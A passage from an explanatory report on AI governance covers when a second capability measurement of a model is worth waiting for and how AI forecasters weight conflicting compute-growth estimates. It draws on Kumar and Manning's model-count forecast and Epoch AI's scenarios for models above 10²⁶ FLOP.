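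If the two mistakes were equally bad, the same report would be worth about three times as much, or 27% of the loss from a mistake. A second measurement is most useful when the probability is close to the bar for acting, and in this case the probability is 49% and the bar would be 50%. With a bar of 10%, the evidence already favors acting so strongly that a second measurement would rarely change the decision.

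These figures hold only if nothing goes wrong during the wait. If the model is already in use, a month's delay could allow the harm the decision is meant to prevent. It is often better to take small, reversible precautions at once and wait for the second measurement before taking large or permanent ones. OpenAI broadly followed this order with Astra, restricting internal work before it had finished measuring what the model could do.

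### What do forecasters document?

Kumar and Manning (2025) made a related adjustment in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast of how many models will exceed compute thresholds. They had two conflicting estimates of how fast the total compute used for AI was growing. Epoch AI's database implied a factor of 6.3 a year, and a separate analysis of chip supply and spending implied 3.4. They gave the lower estimate three times as much weight because its derivation was more detailed, producing a growth factor of 4.1 a year.

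They call this weighting "subjective" and show results for other weightings in an appendix. The choice of weighting matters because differences in growth rate compound. Over four years, compute would grow about 130-fold at the lower rate, 280-fold at the combined one and 1,600-fold at the higher one. The calculation resembles shrinkage with a weight of 0.25 on the database's figure, but the weight came from a judgment about the quality of the two analyses, not from estimates of their variances.

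Epoch AI checked whether its forecast was plausible by adding up the electricity that all the projected training runs would need in 2030. Two of its three scenarios required an unreasonable amount, so it lowered its assumption about investment in the largest runs. It also compared its assumptions with forecasts from 13 staff members, which roughly agreed, though colleagues who work with the same data aren't an independent check.

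Epoch AI publishes its three scenarios side by side, with about 10, 30 or 80 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, so readers can see how much the forecast depends on the assumptions. Both forecasts disclose the judgment behind their adjustments, but neither shrinks a single-source figure for one model. The California law and the Commission's rules for estimating compute don't require such an adjustment, and it is unclear whether any regulator or auditor makes one routinely.
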